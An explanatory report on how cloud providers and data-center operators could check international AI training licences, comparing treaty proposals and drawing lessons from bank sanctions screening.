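# Cloud providers and data-center operators as enforcement points for international AI licences

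## What would it mean for a cloud provider to check an AI licence?

Some proposals for the international control of advanced artificial intelligence would require a developer to hold a licence before training a very large model, and would rely on the companies that run large computing clusters to turn away anyone without one. Suppose a developer asks a cloud provider for 30,000 specialised chips for three months. Today the two would agree on the price, dates and location, and the provider would then grant access. Under a licensing regime, the provider would first have to see a valid licence, issued under an international agreement, authorising that developer to carry out that particular training run. If the developer had none, the provider would have to refuse the order, just as a bank must refuse a payment to someone on a sanctions list.

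The provider would have to verify that the customer has a licence and stays within its terms. The licensing body, not the provider, would judge whether the planned model is dangerous. That body would be either an international agency or a national regulator acting under the agreement, and it would issue licences and could withdraw them.

### Training, chips and clusters

The AI model behind a chatbot is a very large set of numbers. During training, software feeds the model examples, measures how far its output is from the desired output, adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this cycle an enormous number of times. Each cycle consists mostly of multiplying and adding floating-point numbers, a computer's version of scientific notation. One such operation is a FLOP, and the total number of FLOP measures the size of a training run. Compute is the general word for the processing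 power used to train or run models.

A chip that sustained 400 trillion operations a second, a plausible rate for a good AI chip, would need about 8,000 years to perform 10^26 FLOP. Thirty thousand such chips would need about three months, which is why the imaginary order above is that size. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) recounts that a US executive order of October 2023 introduced reporting requirements for models above 10^26 FLOP, which no model had then crossed, and that the European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on models above 10^25. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. There is no agreed threshold for an international licence, so "frontier-scale training run" here means any run large enough to need a licence under the proposed regime, wherever the negotiators set the threshold.

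The chips training one model must exchange results constantly, because each round of adjustments depends on the last, so thirty thousand chips scattered around the world would not ordinarily be suitable. Developers therefore prefer a cluster, which is thousands of chips, usually on one site, with very fast connections between them and enough electricity and cooling to run them all at once. Few companies can build one. According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), AI developers often rent because the upfront cost of building is high and large operators have economies of scale. The customers who would matter to a licensing regime run workloads that cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

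The proposals start from the fact that chips are easier to control than data and algorithms, which are easy to copy and hard to withhold. Chips are physical goods, so a supplier can count them, measure their speed and deny them to a particular customer. A project that needs tens of thousands of them is also difficult to hide. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield base their case for governing compute on these properties and on the small number of firms in the supply chain.

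Better algorithms and hardware keep lowering the compute needed for any given ability, so a fixed threshold misses more and more of the systems it was meant to catch. Some powerful specialised models also need little compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10^23 FLOP to train, less than a thousandth of the former US reporting threshold. A licence check at the cluster is designed to address risks that come with scale, so it will miss a small model that turns out to be dangerous.

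### Who runs the machines

From here on, "compute operator" means any company that runs a large AI cluster, whether it rents out the capacity or uses it itself. "Cloud provider" is too narrow a term for the companies that would have to check licences. Heim and colleagues define "compute providers" just as broadly, because otherwise an AI company could escape the rules by calling its usage internal. They exclude services that only offer access to a finished model, so a business that pays to use a chatbot would never be checked.

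Large public clouds, such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, rent computers to many kinds of customers, nearly all of whom have nothing to do with frontier AI. Specialised AI clouds such as CoreWeave mainly rent out AI chips, often in large blocks to a few clients. Colocation companies such as Equinix provide a building with power, cooling and guards, and their tenants bring their own machines. Resellers buy computing capacity from other companies and sell it on. Owner-operators, such as Meta, are developers that train their models on their own clusters.

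These categories overlap in practice. Google rents out chips and also trains its own models on them, and a specialised cloud may rent space in another company's building and get customers through a reseller. Several companies can therefore be involved in a single training run, each with different information about it and a different way to stop it.

| Kind of company | What it can ordinarily see | What it can switch off |
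|---|---|---|
| Large public cloud | The account holder and its payments; the number and type of chips, the hours of use and the network traffic | One customer's access, or particular machines |
| Specialised AI cloud | Much the same, though less of the activity on a machine when the customer rents the whole machine and installs its own software | One customer's access, often to an entire cluster |
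| Colocation landlord | The tenant's identity, the floor space and the power draw | Electricity, connections or entry to the building, which stops all the tenant's work there and not just one run |
| Reseller | Its own customer's identity and orders; usage data only as far as the underlying cloud shares them | The customer's account, but not the machines themselves |
| Owner-operator | Everything, including code and training data | Any run, by its own decision |

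A data-center landlord runs the building and its tenant runs the cluster, so the duty to check a licence would fall on the tenant. A treaty could leave landlords out altogether, or it could require them to know who their tenants are and to cut the power on an official order. A landlord could tell from power draw alone that a tenant is running a great many machines, but could learn very little about what the machines are doing.

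When a developer rents computing power through a reseller, the cloud provider that owns the chips sees the reseller as its customer. The reseller knows the developer but doesn't control the hardware. Unless someone has a duty to check a customer's own customers and ultimate owners (known in financial regulation as "look-through"), the provider may do everything correctly and still not know whose model is being trained on its chips.

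The problem is different when an AI developer owns the data center it uses. Heim and colleagues want operators involved partly because governments otherwise depend on what AI companies report about themselves, which may be unreliable. A separate cloud provider's billing records offer a second account of the same events, but governments lose that account when the developer and operator are one firm. The firm can monitor its own run and stop it, but has a strong commercial reason to let it continue.

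A cloud operator seems able to check some kinds of licence condition without reading its customers' files. It can see how many chips a customer uses, of what type and when, and how much internet traffic passes through the cluster. Traffic helps to distinguish training a model from running a finished one, because a cluster that serves users needs constant internet traffic, whereas a training cluster typically reads data stored on site. Heim and colleagues conclude that operators can likely develop ways to recognise a frontier training run and add up the compute it uses. They base this on an analysis of existing techniques, and they list resistance to deliberate evasion among the problems still open.

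Without direct access to a customer's code and data, an operator cannot currently verify what data went into the training or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. An operator could police a licence that fixes the developer, the dates and the maximum FLOP. If the licence also forbade training on certain biological data, for example, somebody else would have to check compliance with that term.

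### The check, step by step

For the order of 30,000 chips, the whole procedure would run roughly as follows.

1. **Identify the customer.** The operator establishes who the developer is, who owns it and what it wants the chips for, a duty that banks call know-your-customer, or KYC.
2. **Recognise that a licence is needed.** The operator works out whether the chips and hours in the order could support a frontier-scale training run.
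3. **Verify the licence.** The operator confirms with the licensing body that the licence is genuine and current, and that it covers this developer and this run.
4. **Allocate.** The operator releases the chips, within the quantity and dates that the licence allows.
5. **Meter.** While the run goes on, the operator adds up the compute consumed and compares it with the licensed total.
6. **Stop.** If the customer exceeds the total, or the licensing body withdraws the licence, the operator cuts off access.
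7. **Report.** The operator informs the licensing body of the compute used, and of any refusal, overrun or shutdown.

Governments have long required private companies to do this kind of work. Heim and colleagues give the example of airlines, which must verify passengers' identities and deny boarding in specified cases. The comparison fits the third and fourth steps, where a customer presents a document and the company either lets the customer through or does not. It fits the second step poorly, because every passenger needs a ticket and the airline can ask everyone for one, while almost no cloud customer would need a training licence. The operator must first work out which customers to ask, and any it misses can avoid the check without forging a licence.

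If a customer orders 30,000 chips at once, the size of the order makes it easy to recognise that a licence is needed. But a developer might already rent a cluster that large to serve its existing models, and later use it to train a new one. It would place no new order, so an operator that checked only new contracts would miss the training run. Operators therefore have to keep checking whether a licence is needed for as long as the rental lasts, alongside the metering.

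A developer may also be able to resume a run that a provider has stopped. Developers save copies of a partly trained model at intervals, so as not to lose months of work to a hardware fault. A developer that has moved its latest copy elsewhere can continue on another cluster, and needs only enough compute to finish the run. Shutdowns therefore need to be reported promptly, so that the next operator knows before the customer arrives with a smaller order. That operator must also be under the same rules. Heim and colleagues say that their scheme depends on adoption by many countries, because AI work could otherwise move to places with laxer oversight.

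### The position in December 2026

No international training licence exists, and no international body has the power to issue one. US export rules, however, already make compute suppliers check who uses their chips, most recently through the Remote Access Rule, in force since 19 November 2026. Under a training licence, suppliers would also have to check what the customer intends to train.

The calls for an international agency fall well short of proposing licences. On 21 September the office of Finland's president published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), in which 22 political leaders asked UN member states to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when models cross capability thresholds. The call is not binding and sets no thresholds, and the United States, China, Britain and France were missing from the list, according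 to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*. France then launched its own declaration, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), whose first commitment is a common framework for evaluating frontier models. The US and Chinese governments had not signed it at its launch, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. In late November UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to agree on a multilateral framework with independent oversight by next year, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*.

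Washington and Beijing agreed in September to hold a separate "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named using the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. Shortly before the two presidents met in Shenzhen, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) described the dialogue's purpose as sharing testing methods and creating a direct alert channel for serious incidents. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said after the meeting that both leaders wanted humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. The same report quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, which would presumably include a licence from an international agency.

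## Who has proposed this, and what would operators have to do?

The idea of making cloud providers check their AI customers began as a proposal for US domestic policy. Microsoft called for a know-your-customer programme for advanced AI, and Egan and Heim then worked out the details in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). Most of the later proposals for international control give cloud providers a smaller role than Egan and Heim did.

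### Customer checks in the United States

The US export controls of October 2022 restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but at that time nothing stopped a Chinese company from renting the same chips over the internet. Egan and Heim started from this loophole but opposed a blanket ban on such rentals, which they thought would reduce US providers' market share and push China towards its own suppliers. Renting also leaves the supplier with more control than selling, because a cloud provider knows how much each customer uses and can cut off access at any time, while an exporter can't recall a chip after the sale.

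Their scheme would apply to customers above a threshold of total FLOP. They suggested starting at roughly the amount used to train GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, which cost an estimated $50 million to train. The provider would collect each customer's proof of incorporation and the names of its directors and owners, and ask what the compute was for. Where relevant, it would also investigate anyone to whom the customer sublet the chips. It would check the answers against government registries and lists, and report customers that fitted a "high-risk" profile, for instance because their funding was unclear or because they wanted far more compute than today's best models need.

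Some customers buy more compute over time, so the provider would keep a running total of chip-hours, with warnings at, say, 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer that reached the threshold without completing the checks would lose access. The total would overstate the size of any single training run, because developers experiment before the final one. Egan and Heim estimate that a developer uses two to four times as much compute in total as in the training itself, so a customer that used 10^26 FLOP may have trained a model on only a quarter to a half of that.

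These checks did not amount to a training licence, because a customer that identified itself truthfully and appeared on no list would ordinarily get its computing power, whatever it planned to train. But Egan and Heim meant them as a foundation for stricter rules. The US government could forbid providers to supply above-threshold compute without a government licence to companies on the Entity List, its register of foreign organisations subject to export restrictions. If it also made the AI companies' voluntary safety commitments mandatory, providers could ask for confirmation that a customer was complying before giving it access. Under an international licensing system, that confirmation would be an official document, the training licence.

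Egan and Heim wanted the United States to bring in other countries through diplomacy first, and to threaten to withhold chips if that failed. In the longer term, they imagined an intergovernmental organisation like the Financial Action Task Force, which sets global standards against money laundering. They were less sure how a regulator would catch a provider that neglected its duties, since the provider would know far more about its clusters than a new government office would. They suggested using outside experts, rewarding whistleblowers and imposing substantial penalties. They pointed out that US banks complied poorly with their reporting duties for over a decade, until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985.

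### Four roles for an operator

Heim and colleagues widened the idea from identity checks to four roles: securer, record keeper, verifier and enforcer.

As a securer, an operator protects the models on its machines. It might use guards, locks and firewalls to stop thieves from copying a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Heim and colleagues think that if customers also invest in their own security, today's measures are likely to keep out opportunistic attackers but not persistent experts with ample resources.

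As a record keeper, the operator stores records of who used which machines and for how long, much of which it already has for billing. If a model caused serious harm, investigators could use the records to find out who had trained it. The operator would not necessarily have to report the records, and might keep them to itself until an authority with legal power asked for them.

An operator acting as a verifier has to compare what customers say with what they do. If a developer declares that it is training several small models, each below the threshold, the operator would check whether the pattern of use fits the declaration or looks more like one large run, and would refer a mismatch to the regulator. Heim and colleagues suggest spot checks for less risky work and continuous monitoring for the riskiest.

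An operator acting as an enforcer withholds or withdraws compute. The simplest example in the paper closely resembles a licence check. The law would forbid an operator to supply compute for a run above a threshold until the developer proved that it had notified the government or obtained approval. Milder measures include slowing a customer's access while someone reviews the case. Operators can easily cut off an account, and already do, but they cannot currently single out a particular model without seeing the customer's code or data.

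A licence check needs the last three roles. Security isn't part of the check, but poor security could defeat its purpose, because someone could steal a trained model instead of applying for a licence to train one.

Heim and colleagues insist on separating verification from enforcement. For example, an operator may cut off a customer because of police intelligence, without having discovered anything itself. Under an international agreement, operators could therefore enforce decisions while inspectors did most of the verifying. The international proposals divide that work quite differently.

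### What the international proposals ask for

Five documents from 2025 show the range of proposals. Their aims differ, and a licence for large training runs is central to only some of them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, July 2026) compared these five with three other works.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "pause button" for large-scale training and gives cloud providers the most explicit duties of the five proposals. Governments or an international body would require providers to verify large customers, document their projects and log their use. Providers would also have to deny above-threshold compute to anyone they hadn't verified, and report unauthorised requests. Those that failed to comply could face penalties ranging from fines to criminal prosecution. The paper also describes offline licensing,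 in which each chip is allowed a limited amount of computation. When the chip has used that amount, it stops or slows down until a national regulator or treaty body grants more.

*A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) proposes a plan to prevent human extinction by AI for at least 20 years. National regulators would run a licensing regime. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the plan includes customer checks by compute providers, approval before training, licences for developers, on-site inspectors and hardware "kill-switches".

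Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), propose something closer to a ban in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They believe that nobody, including regulators, knows how to make an AI safe if it is much smarter than people. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP. Coalition authorities would have to approve and monitor training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Owners would have to keep all but the smallest groups of AI chips in monitored facilities.

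In Chapter 8 of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) relies mainly on national law and on controls built into chips. Countries would cap the compute behind any AI output at 10^27 FLOP and require reports from 10^25 FLOP. Regulators would grant licences in tiers according to a system's capability, based on audits and the developer's safety case. The chips could enforce a limit by running only while a "governor" kept renewing their permission. Aguirre says little about cloud providers specifically, and Koopmanschap and Barten find no duty on them to check customers.

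The fifth document, *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), surveys methods and recommends no single treaty. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, where the team is based, describes the work as an exploration of five families of possible agreements. Koopmanschap and Barten find approval before training among its measures, but they list no threshold for it.

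| Proposal | Who would license | Who would check | Threshold for training | What the operator does if a check fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | A national regulator or treaty body, through compute budgets on chips | Cloud providers check customers; regulators audit providers | 10^25 FLOP, given as an example | Denies compute above the threshold and reports the request |
| *A Narrow Path* | National regulators | Compute providers check customers; inspectors visit sites | Licence from 10^25 FLOP; ban above 10^27 | Koopmanschap and Barten list customer checks and kill-switches, but no procedure for refusal |
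| Scher and colleagues | Authorities of a coalition led by the US and China | Inspectors and monitoring equipment | Approval from 10^22 FLOP; ban above 10^24 | Powers off chips whose use inspectors cannot verify |
| Aguirre | National regulators, by capability tier | Regulators and auditors, with controls in the chips | Reports from 10^25 FLOP; ban above 10^27 | Has no separate duty to refuse; chips can stop when their permission lapses |
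| Harack and colleagues | Depends on the agreement | Inspectors, cameras and devices on or near the chips | None | Depends on the agreement |

Whether there is anything to license depends on the thresholds. The order for 30,000 chips for three months would provide about 10^26 FLOP. *A Narrow Path* would require the developer to get a licence for it. Aguirre's plan would require the run to be reported to the regulator, and the need for a licence would depend on what the model could do. Scher and colleagues would forbid it, because at the rate assumed earlier, 400 trillion operations a second per chip, the cluster would pass their limit within 24 hours.

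Al Ramiah and colleagues' proposal is less clear. They mention 10^25 FLOP as a possible "initial ceiling" that would trigger closer scrutiny, but Koopmanschap and Barten say the proposal prohibits training above that level. Koopmanschap is an author of both papers. Koopmanschap and Barten also describe Aguirre's 10^25 FLOP as a licensing threshold, but his chapter requires only reporting at that level.

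Even proposals that use the same number may count different computation. Keep The Future Human's *Appendix A* would count all the computation that could have affected an AI's output, including data preparation, training and running the finished model. A cloud provider could add up the computation done on its own machines, but would have to rely on the developer or other operators for the rest.

### How often the proposals rely on cloud providers

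Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory sorted the measures in eight proposals by purpose. Only two, by Al Ramiah and colleagues and by Miotti and colleagues, include know-your-customer (KYC) checks for compute providers. Four require an authority's approval before training: *A Narrow Path* and the works by Scher and colleagues, Aguirre, and Harack and colleagues. Only Scher and colleagues would restrict cloud access for countries outside the agreement or gather chips into monitored facilities.

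On that count, *A Narrow Path* is the only proposal that includes both parts of the check described here, prior approval by an authority and customer checks by compute providers. On-site inspectors are far more common, appearing in seven of the eight proposals, all but Aguirre's.

The comparison covers proposals with detailed enforcement measures and leaves out those that introduce a single policy. Egan and Heim's scheme would probably have been excluded on that basis, so the count understates the interest in customer checks. Three of the eight are studies of verification that the table above omits. Wasil and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, examine ten ways to detect unauthorised training or data centers, and Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six layers of verification. The third is a catalogue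 by Scher and Thiergart, which MIRI's *Summary* (2026) dates to November 2024. Such studies are mostly about how one government could check on another, and a cloud provider's customer files are not an obvious way to do that.

The eight are not independent of one another either. Scher is an author of three of them, and Al Ramiah and colleagues took most of their mechanisms from the catalogue he wrote with Thiergart. Heim, who developed the case for customer checks, is an author of the study by Baker and colleagues, which doesn't include these checks. Still, the count does show that customer checks are a minority choice among people who have thought in detail about enforcing an AI treaty.

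### Check the customers or guard the chips?

The main disagreement is over how much of the checking a government can leave to the company that runs the cluster. Al Ramiah and colleagues, like Egan and Heim, would have operators vet their customers. Scher and colleagues would bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. The H100 is a widely used Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips until engineers could develop tamper-resistant monitoring devices to do some of the inspectors' work.

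The case for using operators is largely practical. They already know their customers, bill them by the hour and can cut off their access. One operator serves several AI developers, so a regulator can reach many developers through a few companies. Heim and colleagues note that far fewer companies can supply frontier-scale compute than can offer bank accounts. Egan and Heim also expect few borderline cases, because most customers use either far less compute than a frontier developer or about as much.

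All of that depends on a high threshold. At the rate assumed above, sixteen chips would take about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, where Scher and colleagues begin to require approval, and many university laboratories could probably afford that. At that threshold, a scheme meant for a handful of customers spending $50 million each would have to vet many small ones, and would largely lose the advantage of low cost. The same sixteen chips would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, which helps to explain why Scher and colleagues can allow groups of that size outside the monitored sites.

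Scher and colleagues justify monitored sites by distrust between governments rather than distrust of cloud companies. They want the United States and China each to be able to verify the other's compliance independently. Beijing would have little reason to trust an American provider's assurance that all its customers had licences, since Washington could order the company to conceal a government project. Washington would have the same reason to doubt a Chinese provider's assurance. A government can use customer checks to find out whether developers in its own country obey the rules, but a rival can't use them to find out whether that government does.

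Koopmanschap and Barten add that if the chips are in known facilities and monitoring leaves inspectors unsure of their use, someone can cut the power to a whole site from one point. Under the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted, hardware stays off when inspectors cannot verify what it is doing. A cloud provider, by contrast, ordinarily keeps serving a customer unless it finds a reason to stop.

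Cloud providers also have limited means of finding one. Some sell "confidential computing", which is designed to make it technically impossible for the provider to see a customer's data. The law review article *Compute Monitoring* describes how encryption and contracts restrict what providers can see. It also warns that US courts may treat providers as government agents if they have no purpose of their own for monitoring customers, which would make the monitoring subject to constitutional limits on government searches. Egan and Heim propose relying on chip-hours and cluster layout, which the provider already knows, though these won't settle every question about how the customer is using the chips.

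Monitored sites also have serious drawbacks. Scher and colleagues concede that their proposed agreement would sacrifice useful AI capabilities, impose losses on industry, create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. They also say that the political will for it doesn't yet exist. The Oxford Martin team regards protecting secrets as central, because a method that is reasonable for road-traffic data may be unusable for state secrets. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only technical feasibility, leaving aside legal, commercial and sovereignty objections. Those objections could well be decisive, since governments would have to let a rival's inspectors into their most valuable data centers.

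Aguirre hopes to avoid much of this by putting the control in the hardware. He argues that verification would need the cooperation of only a handful of companies, because so few make advanced chips, and that overseers could monitor only usage signals, without access to models or data. He believes that existing chips already have the features needed for a first version. Al Ramiah and colleagues are more cautious. They report an estimate that offline licensing could be ready within a year as an update to the chip's built-in software, but they rate its resistance to tampering as low. Stronger tamper-proof modules would take several years of research.

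The proposals can be combined. Both proposals that have customer checks also include on-site inspectors, so the operator could vet the customers while inspectors vetted the operator. This seems the most workable division of labour for a licensing regime. A provider can handle routine orders much more cheaply than a foreign inspector can, and other governments would not have to rely on the provider's own account of the result. This arrangement would still cover only declared or discovered clusters, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden ones to fail first as thresholds are lowered.

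## How do banks screen against sanctions lists, and how much of that carries over?

When a government sanctions a person or company, it forbids others to deal with them and relies on banks for much of the enforcement. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, defines sanctions screening as comparing one string of text with another to find similarities that suggest a match. One string comes from the bank's customer and payment records, and the other from an official list of sanctioned parties or places. Banks do more than match names, and some of the other steps are closer to a licence check.

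### From a new account to a blocked payment

When a trading company applies to open an account at a US bank, the bank must verify the company's identity and ask what the account is for. These requirements come from the standards of the Financial Action Task Force, which governments write into their national laws. The bank must also identify the beneficial owner, the individual who ultimately owns or controls the company. Companies often belong to other companies, so the bank may have to trace several layers of shareholders to find that person. It must then keep this information up to date and watch for payments that don't fit the customer's stated business.

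The bank screens the names of the company and its owners, and later the parties to each payment. When the software finds a possible match, or "hit", an employee usually has to investigate. The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which administers US sanctions, revised its advice on handling hits in September 2026. OFAC says the bank should first find out which list produced the hit, because screening software often searches lists on which OFAC gives no guidance, such as the FBI's Most Wanted List.

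The employee then compares everything in the list entry with what the bank knows about its customer. An entry may include former names, a date of birth, a passport number and known addresses. If only the surname matches and the date of birth is different, the hit is probably false. A shared address may be weak evidence of a match, because many businesses can register at the same one. If details are missing, the bank can ask for documents such as a company's registration papers.

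If the bank can reasonably rule out the match, it may go ahead with the payment. Otherwise it follows its own procedures, usually by passing the case to its compliance staff. OFAC used to advise banks to phone its hotline if they found several similarities, but it now says it does not confirm matches and wants firms to decide for themselves. Operators couldn't check licences that way, because their own records don't show whether a licence is still valid. They would need an answer from the licensing body.

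Even a genuine match doesn't always stop the payment, because OFAC can permit dealings that its sanctions would otherwise forbid. It does this through either a general licence for a whole category of transactions or a specific licence for a particular applicant. The bank has to check whether a licence or exemption applies. This check is the part of sanctions work that most resembles enforcing a training licence, because the customer needs official permission and the bank must make sure that it covers the transaction.

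If there is no such permission, the bank must block or reject the payment. To block it, the bank freezes the money in a separate interest-bearing account, from which nobody can withdraw it without OFAC's authorisation. To reject it, the bank declines to carry out the payment. Banks reject payments when sanctions forbid the deal but no blocked party has an interest in the money, as with some business involving a sanctioned country.

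In both cases the bank must report its action to OFAC within 10 business days and include supporting documents such as invoices or payment instructions. It must also keep records of how it investigated the match and what information it relied on.

### When a listed party owns the customer

A sanctioned businessman could avoid a name match by paying through a company. OFAC therefore applies its 50 Percent Rule, which treats a company as blocked if blocked persons together own 50% or more of it, directly or indirectly, even when the company itself is not on any list.

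The rule adds up the stakes of different blocked persons, so a company is blocked if one of them holds 30% and another holds 20%. It also applies through chains of ownership. If a blocked person owns half of company A, and A owns half of company B, then both companies are blocked, even though the person's economic share of B is only 25%. If the person's stake in A were 49%, and no other blocked person held shares in either company, neither would be blocked, even if A owned all of B.

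A sanctioned owner thus has a reason to sell a few shares or give them to a relative. OFAC's *Guidance on Sham Transactions and Sanctions Evasion* (2026) warns that giving up property on paper does not end a blocked person's interest in it. Vladimir Potanin, one of Russia's richest men, transferred a Cypriot company to four Liechtenstein foundations, each for the benefit of one of his young children. OFAC concluded that he still had an interest in the foundations and stopped their money from moving through US financial institutions. Signs of a sham transfer include a sale on uncommercial terms, a transfer close to the date of the sanctions, and the former owner's continued use of the property.

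The advisory doesn't have the force of law, and none of its warning signs is decisive. The law firm Davis Polk sees a tension between this approach and the 50 Percent Rule, since OFAC has treated a trust as blocked because a blocked person could direct it, even though that person owned less than half. A bank can calculate ownership percentages from a share register, but it has to investigate and use judgement to find out who controls an entity.

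US export controls may soon have a similar ownership rule. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Entity List, and the restrictions on a listed company have not traditionally applied to its legally separate subsidiaries. In September 2025 BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which would extend many of these restrictions to foreign companies at least 50% owned by listed parties. It suspended the rule for a year that November, after trade negotiations with China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Until January 2027* (2026) notes that the US-China trade truce is due to end on the same date, so a further delay seems quite possible.

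If BIS's 50% rule takes effect, searching the US government's Consolidated Screening List will no longer be enough. The list contains only named parties, so exporters would have to find out for themselves who owns a party that isn't on it, according to National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026). The rule would cover ownership but not control through board seats or management rights, though such ties might still call for closer checks.

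A training licence should cover only the developer named in it. It makes sense for a prohibition to extend from a parent company to its subsidiaries, but if a licence did too, a developer could get a licence for one company and train with several.

A developer that failed to get a licence might set up a new company under a friendly owner, but that company would need its own licence. The licensing body could then investigate its ownership once, instead of every operator repeating the work. Operators would still need to know who owns their customers, because several small customers may be one developer splitting its rental to stay below the threshold.

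### How accurate is the screening?

Regulators test screening systems by entering the names of sanctioned parties and counting how many the software catches. The Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates (CBUAE) enters the names exactly as listed, then versions that an algorithm has altered. It has made these tests a permanent part of its supervision. The Finnish Financial Supervisory Authority tested 17 credit institutions and payment companies in test environments that had to mimic their live systems.

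Sweden's regulator, Finansinspektionen (2024), found that no bank's automated controls caught every name. Larger banks generally did better than smaller ones. Each bank had tuned its own system. The systems were much less effective at catching altered names than exact ones, particularly when screening customers rather than transactions.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) reportedly found a similar gap. In its tests, 90% of alerts correctly identified the sanctioned party when the name was exact, but only 75% did when the spelling was slightly different. AML Analytics' *Sanctions Screening Regulatory Requirements in 2026* (2026) attributes these figures to the FCA. AML Analytics sells tests of screening systems, so it has a commercial interest in their failures.

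Altered names are hard to match because software compares them without knowing what the words mean. A common method counts the single-character edits (insertions, deletions or replacements) needed to turn one name into another. Changing "NPC International" to "NVC International", meant here as a different company, takes one edit in 17 characters, for a similarity of 94 out of 100. Changing it to "N.P.C. Int'l", the same company, takes 12 edits, for a score of only 29. Software can expand common abbreviations before comparing names, but this doesn't cover every variation.

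The bank sets a threshold above which a score counts as a hit. Raising it stops fewer innocent customers but misses more sanctioned parties. In *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, Allen and Hatfield (2025), who work at the US Federal Reserve, tested whether large language models could reduce both errors at once. They took company names and street addresses from OFAC's lists and used a language model to help write near-matches, some for the same party and some for a different one. They then had other language models and conventional software score 2,756 pairs.

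On average, the larger language models produced 92% fewer false alarms than the best conventional method and found 11% more of the true matches. But they took about three minutes to make 400 comparisons, which conventional software finished in seven thousandths of a second. The test covered ten mostly Western countries and no names of individuals, so it left out many of the hardest cases, such as names transliterated from Russian, Arabic or Chinese, which are common on OFAC's lists.

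Both the regulators' tests and this experiment use planted names, so they measure how well software recognises a known target. They can't show what share of real sanctioned payments gets through, because a payment that nobody flags doesn't appear in the statistics.

Many failures come from weak procedures more than from misspelled names. The FCA's *Sanctions systems and controls in our firms* lists weak due diligence, poor handling of alerts and poor screening among the most common root causes of reported breaches. It also lists the management of frozen assets and compliance with licences, the part of the work closest to what operators would do. About two-thirds of the firms in one part of the FCA's review said they updated their lists within a day of a change, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes findings from a review of sanctions systems and controls* (2026). The FCA also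 found errors and omissions in lists bought from vendors.

Global Trade Review's *FCA fires warning over sanctions screening following industry probe* describes a wholesale bank where a connection between two internal systems failed and payments went unscreened for an extended period. Routine monitoring missed the fault, which the bank found only in a later internal review. Better name-matching software would not have helped, because the payments never reached it.

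### Lists of the forbidden and registers of the permitted

A bank normally serves anyone who isn't on a sanctions list. Under a licensing regime, an operator would refuse an order for frontier-scale computing from anyone who isn't on the licence register. Failing to match a customer to their entry can therefore lead a bank to serve someone it should have refused, but lead an operator to refuse someone who holds a licence.

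| What goes wrong | Bank with a sanctions list | Operator with a licence register |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's name is misspelt or altered | A sanctioned customer may get through | A licensed customer may have to wait for a correction |
| A new entry arrives late | The bank may serve a newly sanctioned party | A newly licensed developer has to wait |
| A deletion arrives late | The bank may refuse someone who is no longer sanctioned | The operator may serve a developer whose licence has ended |
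| The customer trades through a new company | The payment may go through until the bank discovers the owner | The new company needs its own licence |
| The connection to the official data fails | Payments may go through unscreened | The order waits, if the rules require a positive answer |
| The firm doesn't realise that a check is necessary | A forbidden payment may go through | An unlicensed training run may go ahead |

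A licence register is safer than a sanctions list for most of these mistakes. A sanctioned party benefits from looking unlike its entry on the list and has no reason to correct a bank that fails to match it. An unlicensed developer gains nothing by altering its name, since it isn't on the register under any name. A licensed developer refused by mistake has good reason to complain and supply better documents. The operator could also ask for an exact licence number, so it would much less often have to guess whether two similar names belong to the same company.

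Banks keep small registers that OFAC describes as "false hit lists", which record parties that resemble someone on a sanctions list but that the bank has already cleared. These lists save work, but a bank that never revisits its list could go on serving a customer whom OFAC has since sanctioned. Similarly, an operator that checked a customer's licence only once could go on serving that customer after the licensing body had withdrawn the licence.

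The register helps only if the operator recognises that an order needs a licence. Banks largely avoid this problem by screening all their customers and most payments. The accuracy of name matching is almost irrelevant to how well an operator would recognise such orders, so error rates from banking can't be used to predict how well a licence check would work.

### Fewer customers and slower transactions

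Banks automate their screening because they process so many payments. If a bank screened ten million payments and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, its staff would have 10,000 false alarms to clear. A compute operator might have only a few dozen customers near the threshold. It could assign a person to each and spend several days on the check, since a contract for tens of thousands of chips takes time to negotiate anyway. Allen and Hatfield regard the slowness of language models as a serious obstacle for payments, but it would hardly matter for these checks.

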